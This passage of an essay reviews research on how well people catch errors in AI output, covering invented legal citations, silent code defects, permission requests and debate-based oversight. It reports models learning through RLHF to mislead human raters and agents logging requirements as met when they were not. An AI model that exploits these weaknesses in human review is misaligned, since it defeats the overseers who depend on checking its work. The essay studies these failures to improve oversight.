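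Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. This supports the worry that immediate feedback could make reviewers less careful if the AI seldom errs, although such feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants when combined with pay.

Kunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which paying people for correct responses and penalising misses reduced the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, larger rewards for rare targets made people find them faster and more accurately, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

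Kunar and colleagues tried simpler methods on people with no medical training. Most of them searched mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. When they were falsely told that they were missing far more cancers than other people, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a cancer but no better at detecting one. Emphasising the medical importance of the task also reduced misses. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped people searching for letters but not those searching for cancers. A lawyer's signature on a filing is a similar promise, so this result is a little more reason to doubt that signatures alone make people careful.

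False alarms would be a smaller problem with citations than in radiology. A radiologist who raises one may send a healthy woman for a biopsy, whereas a lawyer who wrongly suspects a citation loses a few minutes looking it up. Making citation reviewers more suspicious, if it can be done, would therefore do little harm.

The comparison with image search is limited because a tumour can be so faint that someone looking at it may doubt it is there. An invented case does not turn up in a database, so a lawyer who looks for it has less room for doubt, although Schwartz still found an explanation for the missing result. The reluctance to report rare targets should matter more for misrepresented citations, where the reviewer has to judge whether a real decision supports the point.

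### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The image searches mostly involved no AI, so they can't show how people respond to an AI system's reputation. Dell'Acqua tested that directly in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants, whose real test scores he had, were good enough at mathematics to interview. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from one of three AI systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told the recruiters with AI roughly how accurate their system was, and paid bonuses of up to $20 for accuracy. The recruiters practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and he analysed the other 32.

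| AI system | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Always right | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters spent far longer on each application with the 75% system than with the 85% system, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. This fits the prediction that people put in less effort when they expect fewer errors. But recruiters with the 85% system were not clearly less attentive than those with no AI. The difference arose mainly because the 75% system made people slow down, so "falling asleep" is a somewhat misleading name for it. The groups did not differ reliably in how many sections of each application they opened.

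Dell'Acqua's best-known finding, that people with the better AI made worse decisions, is much less secure. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance. The difference approached statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis) only when he also counted how confident the recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy gap would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time. He also points out that the instructions used different words as well as different percentages to describe the two systems, so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to.

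Collins also makes the more basic objection that the 85% system alone would have been right 85% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters using it. The recruiters lost accuracy by overruling good advice. Even those who knew that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases went against its advice about 15% of the time, although accepting all of it would have earned them the largest bonus. The experiment therefore shows that AI quality affects how much time people spend, but it is weak evidence that better AI makes people worse at stopping errors.

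### Choosing a less reliable AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) works out when an employer would do better by deliberately choosing a weaker AI, if people work harder alongside one. In one version of the model, the AI finds the best option with probability E, and the company then follows it. If the AI finds nothing, the company relies on whatever a human worker has found. The worker decides beforehand how hard to search, and a better AI makes that search less likely to matter.

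In their simplest example the worker's chance of finding the answer equals 1 − E. If the worker and the company want the same thing, the chance that at least one of them finds it is:

**E + (1 − E) × (1 − E)**

With no AI, E is 0 and the worker always succeeds. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the worker puts in half the effort and the combined chance of success falls to 75%. That chance is 91% at E = 0.9 and returns to 100% only with a perfect AI. An imperfect AI would therefore leave this company worse off than having none. If the company has to use an imperfect AI, it prefers one that succeeds 10% of the time, which also gives a combined chance of 91%, to one that succeeds half the time.

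The example is extreme because the worker always succeeds without AI. If the worker succeeded only half the time alone, and effort fell in the same proportion, every improvement in the AI would raise the combined success rate. Athey and colleagues show that the company always prefers a better AI if effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or if the worker's goals differ enough from the company's. Their result shows only that holding back an AI can make sense.

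This version of the model also fits invented citations imperfectly, because it treats the human as a backup who steps in when the AI has found nothing. ChatGPT gave Schwartz an answer every time, and the reviewer had to notice that the answer was false. An employer who made such a system worse to keep people alert would add errors and hope that people caught the extra ones as well as more of the old ones. Dell'Acqua's findings on recruiters give little reason to expect that.

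### Neglect or bias

One explanation for the failure to check is that people are responding sensibly to their incentives. Checking takes time, errors are uncommon and may go unnoticed, and somebody else bears much of the damage. This explains why opposing lawyers, who gain from finding a fake, sometimes look up citations that the lawyer who filed them did not. It also explains, without assuming that people are careless or confused, why they spend less time checking when they expect the AI to be right.

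The other reading is that people trust machines more than the evidence warrants, and that incentives only partly correct this. Shaw and Nave's participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they were given pay and feedback. Lapses of attention may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and conclude in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that mind wandering is the main reason people miss the rare ones. People don't choose when their minds wander, though they may let them wander more when little is at stake.

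Most of the evidence fits either reading. The lawyers in *Ibach* and *Lacey* who filed more fabrications after a specific warning are harder to explain as sensible neglect, since they knew someone was looking up their citations. But two published cases can't show how common this is.

Mistaken beliefs make the two readings hard to separate. A lawyer who wrongly thinks a research tool never invents cases may be following the decision model perfectly, but with the wrong value of p. Telling that lawyer the true error rate should be enough to start the checking. Ignorance can't explain why a reviewer who knows both the error rate and the penalty still doesn't check when checking is clearly worthwhile.

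An experiment could test this by recording which cases lawyers open while changing their incentives one at a time. Suppose the lawyers know p is 0.03, stand to lose $50,000 and would spend $600 on checking, as in the earlier example. Auditing enough briefs to raise the chance of exposure from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the expected loss from $450 to $750. If neglect is a response to incentives, lawyers who had been skipping the check should start checking. Because their costs and fears differ, the average rate of checking might rise smoothly even if each lawyer switched abruptly, so the researchers would need to follow individuals. If many lawyers still did not check when the expected loss was ten times the cost of checking, incentives alone would not explain the neglect.

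Another test would cut the time a check takes to almost nothing. Software could open each cited decision at the relevant page beside the draft, so that the lawyer would only have to compare the two. Lawyers who skip checks to save time should then catch nearly all the invented quotations. If lawyers looked at both texts and still approved quotations that were not in the decision, the time needed to check could not be the reason.

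## Studies of people supervising AI agents

The argument from citations predicts that reviewers will miss more errors when checking is harder. Testing this requires errors that a reviewer can find only by thinking about the work. Software is a good source of them because people already hand whole programming tasks to AI agents, and researchers can run the finished code to find out whether it is right.

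### What a supervisor sees

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. It acts through tools, such as one for running code, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats having such tools as the defining feature of an agent. An agent's supervisor can usually see a trace, which records the agent's steps and its stated reasons for them, and then the result. Some agents also ask permission before certain actions, such as running a command that could delete files.

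People who supervise AI agents make few of the detailed choices. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average. A person reviewing the result is therefore mostly judging the agent's choices, and may not realize that there was a choice to make.

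For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time and mainly reviewed its finished code. One read every line, but others took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct or assuming that the agent had followed the plan it presented. Fixing a mistake also created more work, because the agent might change other parts of the code and the developer then had to review it all again.

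Passing tests are weak evidence that code is correct if the agent also wrote the tests, because an agent that misunderstands a task can build the same misunderstanding into both. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that such tests are not independent evidence, and that the developer now has to check whether they capture what the code was meant to do. Wang and colleagues also found that agents' solutions to a standard set of programming problems were consistently longer than the reference solutions, which gives reviewers more to read.

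### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on silent errors. In it, 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming worked on six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two tasks and had an error that made the automatic checks fail for another two. For the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

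Before submitting the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, but they more or less had to, because they could not hand in code that failed the checks. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and they did much better on the next three.

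| What participants did about silent defects | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect (including one per round found another way) | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

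Whether these people missed defects because they didn't look or because they didn't recognise them depends on what counts as looking. If any extra effort counts, they checked 92% of the defective programs and recognised about half of the defects in them. If looking means producing evidence that could expose the defect, they checked 49% of the defective programs and recognised 86% of the defects in those.

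These two definitions are equivalent for an invented case, because searching for the case is enough to expose it. With code, a reviewer also has to work out what to test. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work. They made an effort but could not have learned much from it. When checking is harder, a reviewer can therefore try to check and still miss the problem, which rarely happens with invented cases. It does happen with misrepresented citations, where a lawyer can open the right decision but read the wrong passage.

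Participants' success varied greatly with the difficulty of the task. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to add up members' charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the total should be zero, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Another program was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged classes that were back to back. To reveal this mistake, participants had to try a class that started at the exact minute another ended, and only 1 of 12 fixed it. Lack of effort apparently wasn't the reason, since participants spent longer on this task on average (8.7 minutes, against 6.1 for the refunds).

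This directly supports the prediction that people catch fewer errors when the check is harder. It also makes the overall figure of 39% hard to generalise, because the researchers chose the six defects, and a set resembling the refund problem would have produced a much higher figure.

Participants had little sense of which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally gave themselves high thoroughness ratings were no more thorough than anyone else, so a manager could not use these ratings to compare reviewers.

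Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1%, and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who had used agents more did no better. Anthropic similarly found that users who seemed to know the subject of their task succeeded more often, with the biggest gain from novice to intermediate knowledge. However, even under Anthropic's strictest measure, passing tests could count as proof of success, and code with silent defects also passes tests.

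The improvement in the second round is encouraging because it came after people learned about their mistakes. They did extra checks no more often than before, but those checks were more likely to expose the defect, and they overlooked the evidence only once. One participant said the results had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Because everyone received the feedback, however, some of the improvement could have come from practice.

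Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether people are more careful after a visible failure. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure made people alert and that a single correct task was enough to relax them again.

The idea that the effect of a failure simply wore off doesn't fit the rest of the data well. If it had, people should have done about as well as those who met the silent defect before the visible failure, who caught 39%, but they caught only 9%. The 11 tasks came from only six people, so a few weak programmers could account for the drop, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The researchers call the finding suggestive.

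Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, which is probably a much higher rate than most developers encounter. If rare errors make people less vigilant, as they do in image searches, the same participants would catch fewer silent defects at work. But developers know their own projects and may care more about the result. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more carefully if it mattered.

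### Answers from an agent that browses the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all technology workers, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

In the first study, people supervised three errands at once. The agent and its supervisor put the wrong food in an online basket in one of nine attempts, and five of ten lists of tuna recipes were wrong. The hardest errand was working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six of those, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six supervisors noticed the estimate but still ended up with a wrong answer.

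In some of these cases, participants did not check the agent's work. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided "I'm just gonna trust it". Others read the agent's log and believed it. One of them accepted a log entry that the agent had added three items to the basket, which contained only two. That person had checked the agent's work only against its own account, much as Schwartz did when he asked ChatGPT about *Varghese*.

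The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the list. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. But a flowchart draws attention to the agent's process, which can be sensible even when the agent misreads a price, and people who accepted wrong answers often said that the process looked reasonable.

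For the third study, the researchers built an interface that marked each requirement on the list as met, unmet or unknown and linked it to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with the new interface and half with a version of the existing one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Existing display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
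| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%. Based on the counts in the table, which are inferred from their published averages, the whole increase came from people rejecting two fewer right answers. The new interface did not help anyone catch more errors. It may have helped people catch errors faster, but with so few people the data are also consistent with no difference in speed.

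The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel surer of a wrong answer are less likely to ask someone else to check it. The interface showed a green tick whenever the agent recorded in its trace that it had met a requirement, even if it had not. The ticks contained no evidence from outside the agent, although a row of them can look like the result of an inspection.

Everyone in the third study was asked to judge each answer and had about five minutes to do it, so few of the misses can have been due to lack of effort. As with the silent defects, participants did check, but they often chose parts where they could be certain, such as the arithmetic, while the error was somewhere else.

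### Why wrong answers can look convincing

The way developers train language models may make errors harder to recognise. In a common method, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. This rewards correct answers, but also wrong answers that look right to the rater.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to approve wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 points for programming problems. In the programming task, the training had the unintended effect of making the model's code harder to read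 and its incorrect programs more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators devised.

The models in that experiment are now old, and developers have changed their training methods, but later work shows that people still find wrong output convincing. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, people accepted almost half of GPT-5's wrong answers. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaufman and others, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, whose title gives its main result. Neither study compared a model before and after training, so they can't show whether training on human approval is still making the problem worse.

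### Requests for permission

When an agent asks for permission, the supervisor can stop a harmful action before it happens. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked most users to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that these users approved 97% of the requests. When the agent presented a plan instead, they rejected it 39% of the time.

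A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. People can also reject a plan because they would rather do something else, even if they found no mistake in it. The important measure is how often reviewers stop a dangerous request, which Anthropic tested in an experiment.

The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

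Because the commands were clearly dangerous, most of the failures probably happened because testers didn't read them. If testers recognised 95% of the dangerous commands they read, they read only about 14% of all the dangerous commands. But Anthropic recorded only their decisions, so some testers may have read the command and decided that it didn't matter, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The fall over the session suggests that repetition tires people, though testers who answered requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50.

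Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had a reason to make human review look bad, but the difference is too large for a modest bias to explain. Adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers rejected just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through.

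Many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. In the earlier Anthropic study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time.

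The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent most from the start.

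Requiring approval does not ensure that people see a need to check, either. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with an AI system for writing literature reviews. The system needed the user's approval to continue past certain points, but 35% of users reported high trust in its summaries without any further checking. The survey measured attitudes, so some of these people may check carefully in practice.

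### Review of AI-written code

Software projects usually have another safeguard after the agent finishes. A developer submits the proposed change as a pull request, which someone else can review before the change becomes part of the project. Many of these reviews are public on GitHub, the most widely used site for this work.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and AI systems alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. Only about 16% of the total had a recorded review by a person.

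That figure is less alarming when compared with how often people review each other's code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, a person had reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. The main difference was in what reviewers wrote. On agents' code, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on human code. Some changes with no recorded review may also have been read, because a developer can read a change and accept it without leaving a comment.

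*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes the projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. If people check less as they get used to agents, one would expect the share to rise. However, the paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

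The results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

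Studies differ on how much discussion agents' code receives. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' code than of human code, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments for four of the five agents it examined. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were careful or that the code needed more repairs.

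All of these studies measure signs that a person looked at the agent's work. None of them counts the errors that reviewers approved, so they provide almost no evidence about whether reviewers recognize errors when they look. A project could have a record of human review for every change and still let through most of the defects that cause no obvious failure.

### Easy and hard checks compared

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, 39% of the silent defects and 54% of the wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study. This is not what we would expect if the number of errors people catch depended mainly on how hard the check is, because the commands were the easiest to check and the silent defects the hardest. Peer reviewers and editors, whose check is also easy, seem to have removed only about 15% of the invented references in biology preprints.

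The people who did better were given one piece of work at a time and had to decide whether it was right. Permission requests, by contrast, interrupt people who are trying to do something else, and peer reviewers mainly judge the science. People who focus on the work they are checking can catch more hard errors than distracted people catch easy ones. The court cases are therefore a poor guide to how well people would do at a harder check if they focused on it.

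But difficulty still matters when people do check, as the gap between the refund and timetable tasks shows (9 of 12 against 1 of 12). Making people check would probably have caught most of the dangerous commands. It would have helped much less with the timetable program, which reviewers spent nearly nine minutes on and usually submitted with the defect still there.

The studies are only roughly comparable because their tasks differed in how often errors appeared as well as in difficulty. Two-thirds of the coding tasks began with faulty code and half of the web answers were wrong, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command among many ordinary ones. Testers who approved it may have done so as much because it was rare as because they were interrupted. To separate these causes, researchers would have to plant easy and hard errors at the same low rate in the same people's work,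 and record what each person opened before approving the work.

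## From citations to more capable systems

Most people who let invented citations through seem never to have looked them up. People who examined an agent's code or web research still missed many errors. To predict how well people will review more capable AI systems, we need to know which of these problems will get worse and what could offset it.

### The strong claim

In the Futurium essay, Priem called the Sullivan & Cromwell case "conclusive" evidence that human reviewers can't catch an AI system's confident errors.

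But human reviewers did catch those errors. Futurium's *Sullivan & Cromwell, 42 Citations, and the Layer Governance Can't Reach*, a related post that is just as pessimistic about reviewers, acknowledges that lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller, found them. One firm's failure can't show that people are incapable of catching such errors when people at another firm caught them in the same document.

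Priem wrongly treats prestige as a measure of how well someone checks. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers earned their reputation through difficult legal work, but detecting an invented case takes little of that skill, so a student who searches for the case will do better than an eminent partner who doesn't.

The related post describes, without giving a source, several layers of reviewers who read the citations, thought they looked right and moved on. Even if this description is accurate, the reviewers didn't compare the citations with anything, so the problem would still be a low checking rate.

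Priem's argument about speed is better. Priem writes that a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift isn't reviewing them. An eight-hour shift would allow less than half a minute for each. This is a good reason to expect reviewers with impossible workloads to fail, but it gives little reason to expect the same of reviewers with manageable ones. Priem thinks no company will voluntarily slow its AI systems to a human pace, because its competitors won't. If so, the obstacle is commercial, and a law or a demanding client could remove it.

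### The modest claim

The argument is easier to defend as a prediction than as a claim that something is impossible. Trained professionals with a lot to lose have repeatedly skipped a check that takes minutes. As AI systems become more capable, their remaining errors will probably be rarer and harder to see, so reviewers will have less reason to look and less chance of recognising an error when they do. Unless something else changes, human review will then stop a smaller share of errors, and nobody should rely on it for an important task without measuring how well it works.

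In the earlier example, a checking rate of 40% and a recognition rate of 95% gave a catch rate of 38%. If a more capable system's errors are so subtle that reviewers recognise only half of those they check, the catch rate falls to 20%. The table shows what different remedies would achieve, assuming that errors are equally common in checked and unchecked outputs.

| Situation | Checking rate | Recognition rate | Catch rate |
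|---|---|---|---|
| Easy check | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Hard check | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Hard check, with a tool that helps people recognise errors | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Hard check, with a perfect tool | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Hard check, with twice as much checking | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Better recognition alone still can't raise the catch rate above 40%. If recognition stayed at 50%, reviewers who checked every output would miss half of the errors.

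Fewer errors can get through even when reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If the old system made 100 errors and reviewers caught 38% of them, 62 would get through. If the new system made only 10 errors on the same work and reviewers caught 20%, 8 would get through. The danger is that people will trust the better system with more work, or with work where one error does much more damage.

### Is judging work easier than producing it?

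How far recognition falls depends on whether judging a piece of work is generally easier than producing it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long disagreed about this. If judging is easier, people could supervise systems that do the work better than they can.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, defended this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they could not play well themselves, and that employers judge their staff in far less time than the work took. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gave the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check.

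Leike also uses academic peer review as evidence. He estimates that a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Reviewers can also agree because they overlooked the same thing, as they presumably did with the invented references in NeurIPS papers from 2025.

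Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Buyers can't tell what a nutritional supplement contains without laboratory equipment, and he notes that poor products often flood such markets. Reviewing a program might also be harder than rewriting it from scratch if the reviewer couldn't safely run it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks verification is usually hard. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) contrasts this view with Paul Christiano's. As Wentworth understands him, Christiano thinks verification is generally easy and so expects people to be able to delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth believes that if he investigated almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. He expects delegated alignment research to have important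 faults that the people in charge likewise don't know to look for.

In another post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gives a mathematical example. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. One commenter replies that a reviewer can reject a program that is too convoluted and ask for a simpler one. The same commenter argues that security flaws are hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out. Another commenter objects that confirming a known flaw is much easier than confirming that no flaws remain.

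Both sides are partly right because they are defending different claims. Wentworth's refrigerator may have faults he will never discover, but choosing it was still far easier than building one. Checking work can be easier than producing it and still be hard. If a project took a year and reviewing it takes a tenth of the effort, the review still takes more than a month.

Citations are much easier to check than to produce. Finding a real precedent for an unusual argument can take a lawyer hours, but confirming that it exists takes minutes. Lawyers still cited invented cases in court filings. Leike's principle compares checking with doing the work oneself, but a lawyer who already has a finished draft from ChatGPT is choosing between checking and not checking.

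The difficulty of checking also varies within a single field. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) argues that some checks in university mathematics are easy and limited in scope, while others require nearly the competence needed to do the work. A student can confirm an integral by differentiating the answer, but judging whether an equation is a sensible model of an epidemic requires knowledge of both mathematics and epidemics. Osano advises students to delegate only as much as they can verify independently.

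Scientific research by AI agents also ranges from easy to check to hard to check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, contrast formal proofs, which software can check step by step, with fields where often the only check available is human opinion or another model's judgement. Of the 24 research systems they examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Without those records, even a diligent reviewer may be unable to tell whether a reported result is real.

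### Critiques from an AI system

Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways to help people judge work they could not easily judge alone. They mostly try to raise the recognition rate.

One method is to have an AI system write critiques of the work. In a recorded talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explains that people struggle to find every subtle bug in a large body of code, but can much more easily judge whether a bug reported by a critic is real. His 2022 essay cites an early experiment in which critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they would have alone. However, critics also report problems that don't exist, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its review of this research.

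AI critics have since become good at finding certain errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not count false alarms, so the study doesn't show how many mistaken criticisms a person would have had to read to find the 93 real errors.

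That reading can be a burden. The AI conference AAAI tried AI reviews in its 2026 peer review, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants valued them for catching technical mistakes that human reviewers overlooked. But they also complained that the reviews were too long, misread papers and created extra work.

A person also needs enough knowledge to judge a critique. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. They credited AI with finding major problems that the human reviewers had missed. But in some comments, they accepted a criticism as reasonable while admitting they were not experts in the method. A scientist in that position hasn't independently established that the criticism is correct.

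Showing people evidence instead of a verdict can reduce this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

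Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving people the search results and quotations the AI had found raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied too much on the AI.

These results also show why better recognition isn't enough. The percentages imply that the AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts, of which 111 were on the 280 uncertain sentences. People therefore examined only 15% of the sentences but 47% of the AI's mistakes, far more than if the sentences had been chosen at random. But the other 125 were in sentences the AI was confident about, which the combined method never sent to a person. Even perfect human judgement on the uncertain sentences would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

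*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) also found a benefit, in an experiment with legal documents. It tested an assistant for checking debt claims when the defendant hasn't responded. The assistant suggested whether each legal requirement had been met and highlighted the relevant passages in the case file. Among 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The largest gains came on requirements that involved searching through many pages.

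### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. Proponents hope each system will expose falsehoods in the other's argument that the judge could not have found alone.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. In each debate, one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

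Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Other people received arguments from a single AI adviser, which defended one of the two statements whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Guessing would give a score of 50%, so more than half of the improvement from debate could have come from making people doubt their false beliefs without leading them to the truth. That explanation fits less well with a separate group, who read debates before discussing them with each other. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, although this gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The discussion itself did not improve their accuracy.

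Carro and colleagues got the best results by combining judges' separate votes and giving more weight to confident judges. This raised accuracy to 65.3%, but more than a third of the group decisions were still wrong. Confidence was a better guide here than in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. An organisation could therefore send the less confident decisions to someone else.

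Earlier results were also mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Oversight methods may therefore have to keep improving just to maintain the same success rate.

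### Letting AI do the looking

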